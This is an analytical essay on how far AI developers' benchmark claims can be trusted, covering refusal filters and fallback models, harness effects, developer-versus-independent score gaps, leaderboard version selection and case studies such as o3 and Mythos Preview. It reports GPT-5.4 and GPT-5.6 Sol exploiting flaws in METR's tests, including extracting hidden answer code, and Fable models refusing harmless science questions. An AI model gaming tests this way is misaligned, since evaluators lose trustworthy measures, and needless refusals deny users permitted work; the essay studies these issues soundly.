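The reply supports little more than the narrow claim that a certain product got about a certain score on a certain date. GPQA Diamond is a simple multiple-choice test with 198 questions, yet Epoch AI's own runs of one open model with different prompts and settings ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Agreement on such a test could easily hide a distortion of a few points. It also can't reveal contamination, which would raise both the developer's score and the outsider's.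 Users of a closed model have to accept what the developer serves, whereas someone who distrusts the host of an open-weight model can try another host or download the weights. Michaelov and colleagues' argument is strongest when it concerns explanations. An outsider may establish that one closed product beats another, but will struggle to show that a better language model is the reason.

### The tests of Claude Fable 5

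The release of Fable 5 combined these difficulties. Its filters screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI development, as well as attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). In Anthropic's chat apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests and the user saw a notice. The programming interface blocked them and gave a reason, unless the tester had switched on a fallback to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over automatically, but the switch was recorded only in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

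Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched the fallback on because the programming interface refused so many requests. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback and 55.56% without it. Together, the two scores help separate refusals from wrong answers. The 37.6-point gap means that Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and it can't have refused more than 44.4% because it answered 55.6% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%.

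The higher score is weak evidence that Fable 5 is better than its substitute. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) gives the older model 92.42% on the same benchmark, which is less than a point lower, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. Neither score shows how well Fable 5 would have done on the questions it refused, which were probably mostly in biology and chemistry.

The filters hardly matter to many buyers, such as law firms, though a biology lab could not ignore them. On Vals AI's overall index, which consists of economically useful tasks, Fable 5's score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures.

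Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before release in support of Anthropic, recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index and included those answers in the score. Anthropic had announced that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be correct, because the first covers benchmark tasks, many of them scientific, and the second covers ordinary customers' sessions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs with checkable outcomes, the filters interrupted about 35% of tasks. The testers published one result for the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and another for all tasks. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on both, with 23.8% and 24.0%.

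| Test | What happened to flagged tasks | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Opus 4.8 answered | 93.18% | The product with the fallback on |
| GPQA Diamond | Counted as failures | 55.56% | The product with the fallback off |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | Opus 4.8 answered (9% of tasks) | 53% | The product with the fallback on |
| Agents' Last Exam | Left out | 22.8% | Fable 5 on tasks that its filters allow |
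| Agents' Last Exam | Opus 4.8 took over during the task | 22.0% | The product on all tasks |
| ProgramBench | Anthropic tested Mythos 5 instead | 84% to 93% | The underlying model, which the public cannot use for these tasks |

Any score measured with the filters on may also go out of date, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* makes this point and adds that a score measured with them off would describe a model the public can't use.

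*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, addressed many of the complaints about fallbacks and refusals of harmless science questions. But refusals remained frequent in Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) scores several benchmarks twice, once counting successes that needed a fallback and once treating every task that needed one as a failure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the stricter method lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. On SRE Bench, where 195 of the 262 tasks needed a fallback, it lowers the score from 60 tasks (22.90%) to 28 (10.69%). Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or 42%, while only 16% of the tasks with a fallback succeeded. Harder tasks, weaker substitute models or work lost at the switch could each explain the difference.

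LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks, when Fable 5.1 refused, it usually did so after starting work. It had typically run four commands by then, and 40% of these late refusals came after it had opened a certain type of data file. Testers can't avoid such refusals by removing the questions that look dangerous.

### Scores that move even with good access

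A tester with excellent access still has to decide what counts as a success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half of the time. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

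With GPT-5.6 Sol the problem was much larger. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness. The model exploited the tests at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with that type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

| Treatment of successes won by cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
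|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Counting a cheated task as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved it honestly without the shortcut. Excluding cheated tasks removes several of the long ones, which are the most informative about a strong model. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

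Test results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so even that result was a lower bound on what the models could do. OpenAI relays these figures in its guidance.

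The choice of harness can change scores even more. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features. The standard harness carries only the model's own notes from one request to the next. OpenAI's features also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The foundation can't read that reasoning, so it can't build its own version of the feature. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness about five weeks earlier, in late July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned GPT-5.6 Sol.

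The foundation now reports both kinds of score, because a shared harness is better for comparing models, while a developer's harness better shows what one model can do. Readers can still confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

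The choice of harness affects the scores of open-weight models as well. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

In guidance from May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to state first what kind of claim they are testing: the most a system can do, how it compares with others, or how well its safeguards resist attack. It then asks them to describe the harness and budget, and to report how they checked for exploited tests, refusals, contamination, broken questions and deliberate underperformance. Those who test the capabilities of OpenAI's models are asked to include at least one run with Codex, the company's own programming tool. OpenAI has a commercial interest in harnesses that raise its scores, but the guidance doesn't simply favour the company,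 because the same advice produces higher estimates of dangerous abilities, and removing successes gained by exploiting a test lowers the scores.

### Why developers keep models closed

Developers defend closed access mainly as a way to prevent misuse. Anthropic says that models of this class make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and it gave their predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners for the same reason. It makes a similar argument about biology. In one exercise, biologists paired with AI experts had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are thin evidence, but a developer that publishes a model's weights before the risk is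 certain cannot recall them later.

The 30-day retention rule helps Anthropic spot attacks spread over many requests, and the company promises not to train on the data. Anthropic has some reason to expect determined attackers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the filters for all kinds of requests, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

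Protecting trade secrets is the other main reason for closed access, and distillation makes it more pressing. On July 22 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, replied that Fable 5 had been public for too few weeks for that. Kimi K3's weights don't settle the question, because the evidence would be in Moonshot's training data. Secrecy can also help evaluators. METR defends confidentiality agreements by arguing that developers will share technical details with a tester who can't pass them on.

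The danger of misuse is a reason to withhold weights and filter requests, and competition is a reason to withhold training data. But neither explains why a developer can't announce version changes, keep old versions available to testers for a while, or mark every answer that came from a substitute model. When Anthropic made its hidden filter visible, it conceded that these reasons hadn't justified hiding it.

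When developers restrict a model because they consider it dangerous, they are also making a capability claim that most outsiders can't check. With the restricted release of Mythos 5, the public has to rely on a few testers whom Anthropic selected. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the hidden filter strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. The restricted release doesn't show that he is right, since a developer with a truly dangerous model would restrict it too.

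## Developers' scores compared with independent scores

Outsiders can test many models, and for these a researcher can subtract the outsider's score from the developer's. If developers inflate their scores, the gap should be positive on average. It will also be positive if outsiders fail to draw out a model's full ability, so a positive gap is good evidence of inflation only when both sides tested the same model in much the same way.

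### Seven developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own for eight models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. For each developer, it chose the best model it had tested. Seven of the developers' scores came from their release papers, blog posts or model documentation. Mistral had not published a score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

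| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
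| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch AI tested each gap separately by dividing it by the standard error of Epoch AI's own score. It looked for results beyond 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone would produce only 5% of the time. The largest results were for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, both 1.0 but in opposite directions. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

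These tests could detect only large gaps. A gap had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant (last column). The tests would miss a true gap of that size about half of the time, because chance can make the measured gap smaller or larger than the true one. A developer that added 3 points to its score would usually have gone undetected.

Averaging the gaps across the seven models gives a more precise estimate. The gaps add up to 8.0 points, so their mean is 8.0 / 7, or about 1.1 points. The squares of the standard errors add up to 51.21, so the standard error of the mean is √51.21 / 7, or about 1.0, if the errors are independent. The 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points, which is compatible with no inflation or an average of 3 points, but not with an average of 5. Six of the seven gaps are positive. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, at least six would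 be positive about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that developers' scores are slightly higher than independent ones.

The margins of error may be narrower than this, because chance in the choice of questions affects both scores alike. That chance alone would give Opus 4.1 a standard error of 3.1 points, almost all of the 3.2 in the table. If the developer and the independent evaluator also averaged many runs, even an excess of about 1 point could reflect a real difference.

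Developers' scores can exceed independent scores by much more if developers use, for example, majority voting, in which the tester asks the model the same question many times and counts only its most common answer. *Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which this raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, from 77.9% to 86.7% on a mathematics competition. Epoch AI found no evidence of majority voting in its comparison, where an increase that large would probably have been noticeable.

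If closed access encourages inflation, closed models should have larger gaps than open-weight ones. The average gap in the table is 1.25 points for the four closed models and 1.0 for the three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3). The standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so seven models are far too few to test the prediction.

### A larger gap across 194 pairs

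A broader comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (2026) from the AI safety research fellowship programme SPAR, found more inflation. Developers' scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). Donahue (2026) writes in *About This Project* that he drew on three public collections of scores. LLM Stats gathers scores from developers' announcements, Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, and Epoch AI's database contains both kinds.

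Donahue looked for cases in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The collections of scores often use different names for the same model, so he used language models to match the names and to help judge whether the two sides had used similar prompts, tools and scoring. Most benchmarks appeared in only one collection, so thousands of scores yielded 194 pairs, and only 15 benchmarks had enough data for comparison.

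American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly. SPAR gives a p-value of 0.29 on the project's home page, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 29% of the time. Donahue gives 0.13 on another page. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while most leading American ones do not, so the result is weak evidence against a large difference between closed and open-weight models.

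The size of the average gap is less certain than the interval suggests. SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project's methodology page, gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, for which the developer reported 83.7% and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. The caption describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the mean excess, which cannot be right if the mean is 5.0. It may have been meant to describe a typical pair of scores, since most gaps could be close to zero while a few very large ones raise the mean. The home page does describe a distribution with a long tail of large positive gaps. The caption could also be left over from an earlier analysis, and the project's website does not show which explanation is correct.

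If the 194 pairs are independent, the width of the published interval implies that the individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Epoch AI's seven gaps all fell between −0.2 and 2.8. A developer that wants to make its model look better has little need to add 15 or 20 points, so many of the largest gaps probably come from different settings or wrongly matched models. The project's own audit found 27 methodological problems. The most serious included a bias towards reasoning versions when choosing among variants of a model, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and arbitrary limits for excluding outliers.

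### Why the two estimates differ

The intervals for the two averages do not overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The choice of benchmark is a better explanation. The setup usually matters little on GPQA Diamond, but on benchmarks where a model has to use tools, a different harness can change the score by more than ten points. A developer's own harness can therefore give a higher score than the standard harness Artificial Analysis uses, without either score being wrong.

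The choice of models may also matter. Epoch AI compared each developer's best model. Many people test a flagship model after its release, so a developer that inflates its score risks embarrassment. Donahue's collection includes many lesser-known models that attract less scrutiny. Mismatched settings could also add to the gap. Developers like to announce the score from the highest level of reasoning effort, and a matching program may pair it with an outsider's test at a lower level.

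SPAR can separate these explanations because it grades each pair by how well the model, benchmark and method match. If the average gap of 5.0 points shrinks to about 1 among the best-matched pairs, most of it comes from settings, but if it stays at 5, inflation becomes the more likely cause. For now, the evidence supports an excess of perhaps 1 point for well-known models on a simple test and about 5 points across a wider range of models and tests, though an unknown share of those 5 points comes from honest differences in method. That share still matters to buyers who plan to use the default settings, because they will get the lower performance whatever the cause.

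*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's general capability twice instead of comparing matched pairs of scores. The first estimate uses benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers has reported a score, and the second uses benchmarks on which none has. If developers tune their models for the benchmarks they report, or report only flattering results, the first estimate should be higher. The difference was not statistically significant. The test is rather crude, because one score reported by one developer puts a benchmark in the first group for every model, and a developer can also tune for a benchmark without reporting a score on it.

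### How few scores have a second source

These comparisons cover a tiny part of the published record. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from one party.

98.2% of scores come from only one party, usually someone other than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test, 383 of 401 models had only third-party scores, 6 had only the developer's and 12 had both. Scores that come only from the developer are most common on agentic benchmarks, which test long tasks with tools. They make up 15.1% of scores there, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Outside checks are therefore scarcest on agentic benchmarks, where the harness matters most and the tasks most resemble the work many customers want done.

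Organisations that reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such groups of scores, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a percentage scale. They also give a much lower figure of 7.2%, but that is a share of the roughly 900 combinations of model and benchmark that more than one party reported on, most of which apparently had no scores on a shared metric to compare.

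The 51.9% figure measures disagreement, not inflation, because it ignores which score was higher. Some of the disagreements do not involve the developer. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, the collection lists 20.9% from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models under one name. Reuel and colleagues warn that errors in matching names can exaggerate disagreement. In another case, GPT-5 scored 84.7% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 according to LLM Stats and 98.9% according to Artificial Analysis. Donahue used these same collections, and here the independent score is 14.2 points higher.

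Readers can rarely tell why a developer's score differs from an independent one. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For 180 combinations with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. Developers may have published some of these details in documents that the collection doesn't cover.

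Open weights let outsiders test a model, but its developer may still release it without independent scores. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models from 2020 to 2026. Only eight included any third-party evaluation, and the Mistral 7B report counted because it mentioned an independent human evaluation. In 22 of the reports, the developer had copied at least some of the scores for rival models from other reports. Copying can spread an inflated score, which makes a rival's new model look worse by comparison than it should.

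Two language models coded the reports for Türkoğlu, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well on whether a report included third-party evaluation. A script confirmed that the passages they quoted existed, but no human has checked the coding. The sample leaves out models whose documentation links to no paper, so the share with third-party evaluation may be even lower among all open-weight models. But these reports usually appear when a model is released, and outsiders can download and test the model afterwards. Türkoğlu did not study closed models, so the count cannot show whether open-weight or closed models have more outside evidence at release.

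### Choosing which version to put on a leaderboard

An independent leaderboard should avoid many of these problems, because one organisation compares all the models in the same way. It can still be misleading if developers choose which versions of their models appear on it. The best-known dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

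In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models under code names. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March. The public saw a score only for the version the developer chose to release. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had tested private versions during those months.

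To measure the advantage of entering several versions of a model and keeping the best score, researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, in Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but noise can still inflate the best score. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 equally good versions would on average score about 20 points too high. The 38-point difference between the larger versions is more than chance would usually produce, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring one.

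The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, adds that a developer who picks a version that is truly better has done nothing wrong, because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help people find the best model.

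Arena has the better argument about luck, since fresh votes remove it. But those votes do not address the objection of Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger. He was disappointed that Arena's reply did not discuss the unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well developers are doing. He also thought the arrangement encouraged developers to game the leaderboard.

A version that wins more votes may not be more capable in other ways. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the experiment cannot show how far a score from human votes would rise. It does show that training can greatly improve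 results on one kind of test while doing little for others. Developers with many models on the leaderboard also receive more Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%.

Llama 4 Maverick's leaderboard score was more plainly misleading. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it ranked above GPT-4o. But the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, not the version people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. The original score may have measured the customised model accurately, but it inflated expectations when it was attached to another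 model with almost the same name. Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Maverick, by contrast, was within the margin of error of Epoch AI's.

Arena has since tightened its rules. After the dispute, it promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. A developer that wants a score while its model is available only on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if the public version differs. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and drops a sentence that had let developers choose a system prompt for a public model.

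Developers can still test several versions in private, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which had entered its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose. Arena supports itself by offering evaluations to businesses and AI developers, according to its *FAQ*.

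### What matching scores can hide

An independent score can match the developer's and still be too high, because contamination raises both. Testing with new questions can reveal contamination that rerunning the old ones would miss. *Large Language Models* describes sharp falls in the scores of GPT-4o and several DeepSeek models on programming problems that appeared after the models' release or training cutoff.

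*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) compared scores on public benchmarks with scores on fresh private tests. By its measure, the overestimation exceeded 100% for some older open-weight models in the Qwen and Phi families. Part of the difference may arise because the private tests are harder or test other skills. Still, open weights don't protect a score from contamination, though they make it easier for outsiders to test the model on new questions.

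Comparing developers' scores with independent scores leaves out every claim that only the developer has measured, and developers have less reason to be careful with those claims. The average gap between the two scores for GPT-5 or Qwen 3 is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of claims such as Anthropic's ProgramBench result for Mythos 5.

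## Announced results that outsiders later checked

Outsiders can sometimes test a claim that only the developer could check at first, once the company releases the model, gives an outside tester access or publishes the model's output. Case reports of these tests can show why a particular claim failed or held up, which an average gap between scores cannot. They are not evidence of how often developers exaggerate, because researchers and journalists mostly write about claims that failed badly or held up very well.

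### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. He had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further to notice and correct its own mistakes. He reported scores of 89.9% on MMLU, 79.7% on MATH (a set of competition problems) and 99.2% on GSM-8K.

Shumer had published the weights, so anyone could test the model. Within days, Artificial Analysis reported that it could not reproduce the scores and that the model did worse than the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and offered access to a private version through a programming interface. That version did much better, though not as well as he had claimed. Artificial Analysis could not confirm which model was answering, however, and some users of a public interface suspected it was passing their questions to Claude.

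Shumer apologised within a week of the announcement. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem denying the suspicion about Claude and blaming a bug in the scoring code for two of the figures. When he repeated the tests, the model scored 70.8% on MATH and 95.2% on GSM-8K, and its MMLU score was slightly higher than first announced. These figures also come from a developer, but he released the weights and test code with them.

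By his account, the original claim was about 9 points too high on one test and roughly right on another, while the files the public first downloaded performed much worse than either set of figures indicated. The open weights let outsiders refute Shumer's claim within days. The private interface added to the confusion.

### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, four months before customers could use it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the foundation itself tested o3 on 100 private tasks from ARC-AGI-1, its first set of abstract puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

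The two runs would have cost about $26 and $4,560 a task at the prices OpenAI later charged for a similar model. A person would solve a task for about $5. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives these results for it on the same private tasks:

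| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 preview | 6 attempts per task | 75.7% |
| December 2024 preview | 1,024 attempts per task | 87.5% |
| April 2025 release | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| April 2025 release | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| April 2025 release | High reasoning effort | No valid score |

At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before it failed or timed out. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks, so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize declined to rank it because the tasks it answered first tended to be easier.

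OpenAI told the foundation that the released model had less computing power for each answer, had not been trained directly on the puzzles, and had been tuned for chat and other products. Outsiders can't tell how much each change mattered because they never got the December version. That version's scores were accurate, but a customer who expected 75.7% from the product and used it at medium effort would have overestimated its score by about 23 points.

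OpenAI's other headline figure was a score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, announced a score of over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article. Other models scored about 2%. Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released model on April 18, 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

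Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's score was 25% and Epoch AI's was 10%: OpenAI may have used a better harness, allowed more computing, or had an easier set of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. Luck in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap. The standard errors are about 3.2 points for OpenAI's score and 1.8 for Epoch AI's, or 3.7 combined, so the 15-point gap is about four standard errors. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, as BusinessGhana notes, but the higher one made the news.

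Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still setting aside when it made the disclosure. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to develop o3. The released model's score is some evidence for this denial, because a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored far above 10%, but the December version could have been different.

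In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the independent test, FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The marketing agency Digital Applied reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that the correction raised models' scores across the board and mostly left their ranking unchanged. Epoch AI's earlier scores had therefore been too low for many models.

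Models now score close to the maximum on both benchmarks. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the corrected FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers in Epoch AI's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anyone who took the lower scores of April 2025 as proof that the December 2024 results were hype would have badly underestimated the models of the next 18 months.

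### Claude Mythos Preview

The public had to wait four months to test o3, but Anthropic did not plan to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public at all. On April 7, 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It offered those partners up to $100 million in credits. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's 244-page documentation was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

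Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and at exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. In its best-known exploitation result, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of trials in a test environment that imitated the Firefox browser, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Critics pointed out that, according to Anthropic's own documents, the environment lacked some of Firefox's defences and nearly all the full successes relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell from 72% to 4.4%. The 72% therefore measures how reliably the model could exploit a good flaw when one was available, and is weak evidence of how many different flaws it could use. Because of the missing defences, neither figure predicts success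 against the browser people actually use.

#### Could small models do the same?

Another objection came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small open-weight models reproduced much of the analysis behind the discoveries Anthropic showcased. If cheap models that anyone can download could do the same work, Anthropic had little reason to restrict Mythos Preview.

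*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, examines AISLE's test of eight models. All eight identified a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully identified a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. AISLE had picked out the relevant code and given the models hints, whereas Anthropic had told Mythos Preview to search a whole program with little guidance. AISLE did not ask the models to build working attacks, which it acknowledged might require a model like Mythos.

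False alarms are a further problem. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that AISLE's models had flagged 18 of 18 samples with a flaw, but also 12 of 18 without one. If ten of a program's 1,000 pieces of code contained a flaw, the models would at those rates flag all ten along with 660 harmless pieces, and someone would have to check 670 warnings to find the ten flaws.

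Semgrep, a company that makes code scanners, ran a test closer to Anthropic's. It told several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to look for flaws in the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs. None found either bug, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models and software that narrowed the search, but did not report finding the OpenBSD one.

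AISLE's results support Fort's thesis that much of the ability lies in the system built around a model. They do not support the stronger conclusion many commentators drew, that small models could already do what Mythos Preview did. AISLE had a commercial reason to play down the model, and Anthropic had one to play it up.

#### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to the model, and described its first tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on two of its simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on one of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model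 to complete all 32, though it averaged 22. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI later received a newer version of the model and reported stronger results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| Simulated network | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, later version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
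| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and solved The Last Ones nine times between them, the later version would get at least six of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. The results from both networks together give stronger evidence of a real improvement.

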